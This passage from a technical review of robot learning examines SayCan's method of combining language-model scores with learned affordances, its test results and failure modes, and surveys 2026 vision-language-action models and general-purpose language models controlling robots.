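In the two-armed version of the test, Wilcox and colleagues also let GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose language model, control the robot through software commands without any demonstrations. It succeeded on 52.4% of attempts with new object categories, compared with 18.6% for π0.5. It was much worse than π0.5 at passing objects between arms and at moving parts such as drawers, and its overall average was lower. Still, this result supports Jang's 2021 idea better than BC-Z did, because a general-purpose model handled unfamiliar objects better than a model trained on the robot's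 own tasks.

Today's models can also fail at the kind of recombination that BC-Z tested. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 succeeded on 94% of attempts at ten standard simulated tasks, but on 39% when one element, such as the object or its destination, changed. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.6% to 14%. The robots often went to the wrong object, the reverse of BC-Z's usual failure. If a program first moved the gripper close to the right object, the policy could often finish the task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to training data in which objects, destinations and backgrounds appear in fixed combinations, so the model learns to follow the picture instead of the instruction. BC-Z's operators guarded against this by drawing tasks at random.

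*VLA-GAUGE* (2026) compared 12 vision-language-action models and found that zero-shot performance was limited and did not rise consistently with model size. Robots have become much better at following video commands. *Zero-WAM* (2026), a system that takes its instructions from videos of people, averaged 47% on seven simulated tasks that were not in its robot training data. BC-Z's 4% came from different tasks on real robots, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

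### How much robot data does a home robot need?

Jang used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of demonstrations, collected by people steering robots in customers' homes. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that a robot can acquire broad abilities from other kinds of data and needs only a little data from its own hardware to learn control.

He estimated, to the nearest order of magnitude, how much data robotics companies now train on: millions of hours of first-person video, hundreds of thousands of hours from handheld grippers that people use to do tasks without a robot, and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on robots. Only a few hours are high-quality demonstrations on the particular robot. The robot demonstrations alone total at least 80 times BC-Z's 125 hours.

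These are one expert's estimates, and the essay includes no experiment comparing the sources. Wilcox and colleagues' results partly support him. Better prior training let π0.5 do better with 10 demonstrations per task than its predecessor π0 did with 100. But earlier training on robots did not always help. In the two-armed test, π0 did no better than a nearly identical model without it.

The evidence on task variety is also mixed. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, performance on new tasks fell substantially, much more than when they removed a random fifth. But Wilcox and colleagues added 736 tasks to their training set and found no consistent improvement. The extra tasks repeated the same verbs with different objects, and each had only ten demonstrations, so they may have taught the models little that was new.

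Jang expects the first two or three general-purpose home robots to go on sale in October 2027. He thinks they will do basic pick-and-place tasks and perhaps fold laundry, and will interest a few thousand enthusiasts before they become useful to most people.

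## Can a language model plan for a robot in a real kitchen?

BC-Z's commands named the objects and the action, but a person in a kitchen is more likely to say "I spilled my drink, can you help?" SayCan uses a large language model to turn such a request into a series of short skills the robot already has.

A language model in 2022 could write a sensible reply to a request, but it had no view of the kitchen and no information about the robot's abilities. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests a vacuum cleaner to a robot that can't operate one. They had the model score a fixed list of skills instead of writing freely.

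### Choosing one skill at a time

Each skill has a text label, such as "find a sponge". The program gives the language model 17 examples of requests and correct plans, followed by the new request, and calculates how probable each label would be as the next step. A value function then estimates each skill's affordance, which is the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's present situation. The program multiplies the two scores, and the robot runs the skill with the highest product. The program adds that skill's label to the text and repeats the process until "done" has the highest score.

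In the paper's notation, $i$ is the instruction, $s$ the situation and $\ell_\pi$ the label of skill $\pi$. The event $c_\pi$ is that the skill succeeds, and $c_i$ is that it makes progress on the instruction:

$$p(c_i\mid i,s,\ell_\pi)\propto p(c_\pi\mid s,\ell_\pi)\;p(\ell_\pi\mid i)$$

This formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress with the probability given by the language model. The first assumption is wrong when a failure makes matters worse, as when a robot drops an open can. The second treats the probability of a phrase as the probability that the action is useful. The two can differ, since Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelled label, or "a" instead of "an", could distort the scores.

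The value function's output also needs adjusting before it can serve as a probability. For picking, it was generally about 0.2 when the skill was impossible and 0.5 when it succeeded, so the program rescales a value $v$ to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{affordance}=\frac{v-0.2}{0.5-0.2}$$

Anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 1 becomes 1. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The value for picking up a sponge might be 0.215, which becomes an affordance of 0.05. All the scores in this table are invented.

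| Skill | Language score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

"Pick up the sponge" has the highest language score, but the robot chooses "find a sponge". Once it is in front of the sponge, the value for picking it up might rise to 0.44, which gives an affordance of 0.8, and the robot would choose that skill next. In the real kitchen, the robot responded to a similar request by finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it to the person, but it did not wipe up the spill.

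"Done" always has an affordance of 0.1, so that the robot stops when nothing else is feasible. The robot therefore chooses "done" only if the language model gives it about ten times the probability of any skill that the robot can easily perform.

### What the robot had learned

For picking, the robot used a policy built like BC-Z's. Its training data included 68,000 demonstrations that operators recorded on ten robots over 11 months. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, and Ahn and colleagues added the 12,000 that passed their checks.

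The affordances for picking came from a separate reinforcement learning system, trained in simulation on images altered to look more realistic. They therefore estimated how well that system's policy would do, rather than the policy that moved the arm, which was trained by imitation. The team used both because the imitation policy succeeded more often, while reinforcement learning supplied the value function.

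The robot's placing and navigation skills were programmed rather than learned. It put objects down with a scripted routine that lowered the arm until it touched a surface and then opened the gripper. It drove using conventional route-planning software, and the team gave it the locations of the objects in advance, so it carried out "Find a sponge" by driving to known coordinates without searching the kitchen.

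These skills also had simple affordances. Placing always scored 1. The score for driving depended on distance, on a scale that ran to 100 meters, so every destination in a kitchen scored close to 1. A rule stopped the robot from repeating a skill it had just completed. In the main test, only picking used a learned value function for its affordance.

### The test of 101 instructions

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five locations. Some paraphrased a single skill, some used vague nouns ("something to quench my thirst"), and others required a long series of steps. Members of the public and office workers suggested some of the instructions, and two instructions contained deliberate typing errors. Three people judged whether SayCan chose the right steps (planning success) and whether the robot carried out the instruction (execution success). Each counted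 as a success if at least two of the three judges said it was.

Planning success was 84% in the mock kitchen and 81% in the real one, while execution success fell from 74% to 60%. With 101 instructions, each rate has a standard error of about four or five percentage points, so the drop in planning could easily be due to chance, but the drop in execution is probably real. If every successful run followed a correct plan, the robot carried out 88% of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one.

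The instructions were new, but the objects were familiar and the real kitchen closely resembled the mock one. The results are therefore good evidence of generalization to new instructions, but much weaker evidence of generalization to new scenes.

In an earlier round of tests with FLAN, an older Google language model, planning success varied with the wording and length of the request. The plan was always right when the request spelled out the steps, as in "pick up the apple and move it to the trash". Planning success was 80% when a less direct verb replaced those steps, as in "compost the apple", and 60% when the nouns were vague. It was 47% for the longest requests, and the robot completed only a third of those. Ahn and colleagues suggest that nouns were harder than verbs because the robot had 20 objects and locations to choose from but only about six verbs.

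They also gave the whole request to the BC-Z-style policy, without a language model to plan. It failed every time, even on requests that needed only one skill, such as holding onto a coke can. The policy had learned a fixed set of commands and, even with sentence embeddings, could not handle these paraphrases. When a program first replaced each request with the most similar known command, success rose to 60% on the single-skill requests but stayed at 0% on everything else.

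### How much did the affordances help?

Ahn and colleagues tested two planners without affordances to measure how much the affordances contributed. One ran the skill with the highest language score. The other let the language model write a plan freely, then replaced each step with the skill whose embedding was closest. They did this with FLAN and later with PaLM, a larger and newer model. The table gives planning success in percent. The last two columns cover 11 instructions that depend on the robot's current state, such as whether it is already holding the can.

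| Planner | All, FLAN | All, PaLM | State-dependent, FLAN | State-dependent, PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 70 | 84 | 64 | 64 |
| Language scores only | 38 | 67 | 18 | 18 |
| Free text, then nearest skill | 43 | 74 | 0 | 36 |

According to the paper's introduction, grounding the language model in affordances "nearly doubles the performance". That is a fair description of the FLAN results but not the PaLM results. With PaLM, affordances raised planning success from 67% to 84%, roughly halving the error rate from 33% to 16%. Compared with free text, SayCan reduced the error rate from 26% to 16%.

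Affordances mattered less with the better language model. PaLM writing freely, with no information about the kitchen, did slightly better than FLAN with affordances. Size does not fully explain this, since a version of PaLM about a ninth as large scored 72% when writing freely, almost the same as the full model's 74%.

However, a better language model can't make up for missing information about the robot's state. If someone asks for a can on the far counter, the right first step depends on whether the robot is already holding the can, and the request doesn't include that information. SayCan planned seven of the 11 state-dependent instructions correctly, compared with two or four for the planners without affordances. The difference is large, but 11 instructions are too few to measure it precisely.

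Scoring labels had another advantage over free text. Asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, the free-text planner wrote "find a drink", which the program converted to "find a coke can". The conversion lost the information that the person wanted something healthy. SayCan scored each drink against the full request, and the robot brought water and an apple.

### Plans that went wrong

Correct plans often failed when the robot lacked the physical skill to carry them out. In a separate test, Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer. SayCan planned 100% of these tasks correctly, but the robot completed only 33%, usually because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. The affordances didn't reflect how difficult the drawer was to open, because the program treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer.

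In the main test, 65% of the planning errors came from the language model and 35% from the affordances. SayCan had trouble with negation, such as a request for something that isn't an apple, and with indirect descriptions, such as a drink with caffeine. On long requests it often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. The low affordance for "done" helped but didn't always prevent this.

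SayCan also had no reliable way to notice that a skill had failed. After each skill, the program added the skill's label to the text, whether or not it had worked. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper, the language model still received a record that the robot had picked it up. "Bring it to you" would then get a high language score, and driving and placing had affordances close to 1, so the robot could finish without delivering anything.

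Ahn and colleagues tried to handle requests containing negation with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the language model writes a short explanation before it plans. If a user asked for something that isn't a fruit, the model might first write that it should bring an energy bar. They show sample runs but give no success rate, and the prompt already contained a worked example with negation.

*Inner Monologue* (2022) addressed unnoticed failures by giving the language model feedback as text. After each skill, other models checked whether it had succeeded and described the scene, and a person could add comments. If the robot dropped the sponge, the text would include that failure, and the model could have the robot try again. Planning therefore depended on the success detector, since any failure it missed would still go unnoticed.

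### Planners that can see

Language models that plan for robots can now usually process images as well as text, which removes the main reason for SayCan's separate affordance scores. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, for example, judges both what would be useful and what is feasible. Briefly's *DeepMind Release Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for Embodied Reasoning* says the model can point to any object the robot can pick up and checks plans against limits on weight and reach.

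Its successor, introduced in April in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026), combines planning with the success detection that Inner Monologue left to separate models, according to a DeepMind passage reprinted by Human Progress. The model can call a vision-language-action model to make the movements, much as SayCan called its skills, but it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels.

SayCan's method of multiplying a language score by a separately trained affordance score does not appear in these accounts of Google's current systems, though other groups may still use it. The method made mistakes easier to trace than they are with a single model, because a person could inspect both scores for every skill at each step and find out whether the language model or the value function had caused the mistake.

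Google still separates planning from movement. In November 2026, Carolina Parada, who also co-wrote SayCan, announced a new vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). A humanoid robot used it at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets out of bins and sort them in the order the production line needed. According to a Chinese report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an ER model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the success rate was 96%. Google did not disclose the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how reliable the robot was. Sorting brackets in a fixed order also tests the planner much less than a vague request in a kitchen does.

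### Language models that control the robot themselves

General-purpose language models have also recently become able to control a robot themselves, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Wilcox and colleagues' test. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that such models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, which is closer to how SayCan works.

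Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared ways of connecting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test when it chose from a list of ready-made movements using text descriptions, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it controlled the robot directly from camera images. Conventional robot software succeeded 30% of the time on the harder test. The list-based setup resembles SayCan without affordances, and its low score suggests that a fixed set of movements can limit a capable model. But this was one company's test on one robot, and direct control cost about $5 per attempt.

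Progress since then has been fast. The Chinese report 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general-purpose language models take the top two places in a ranking of robot policies, ahead of every model built for robots. Most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved, and the language models are still slow. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay between commands to the models' reasoning time and to internet speeds.

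Household work is still difficult for language models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave them control of a simulated humanoid and tested them on ten tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

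Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored perfectly on adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. To load the dishwasher, the robot had to move one dish from the table to the rack, which it did in five of 90 attempts across all models. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.
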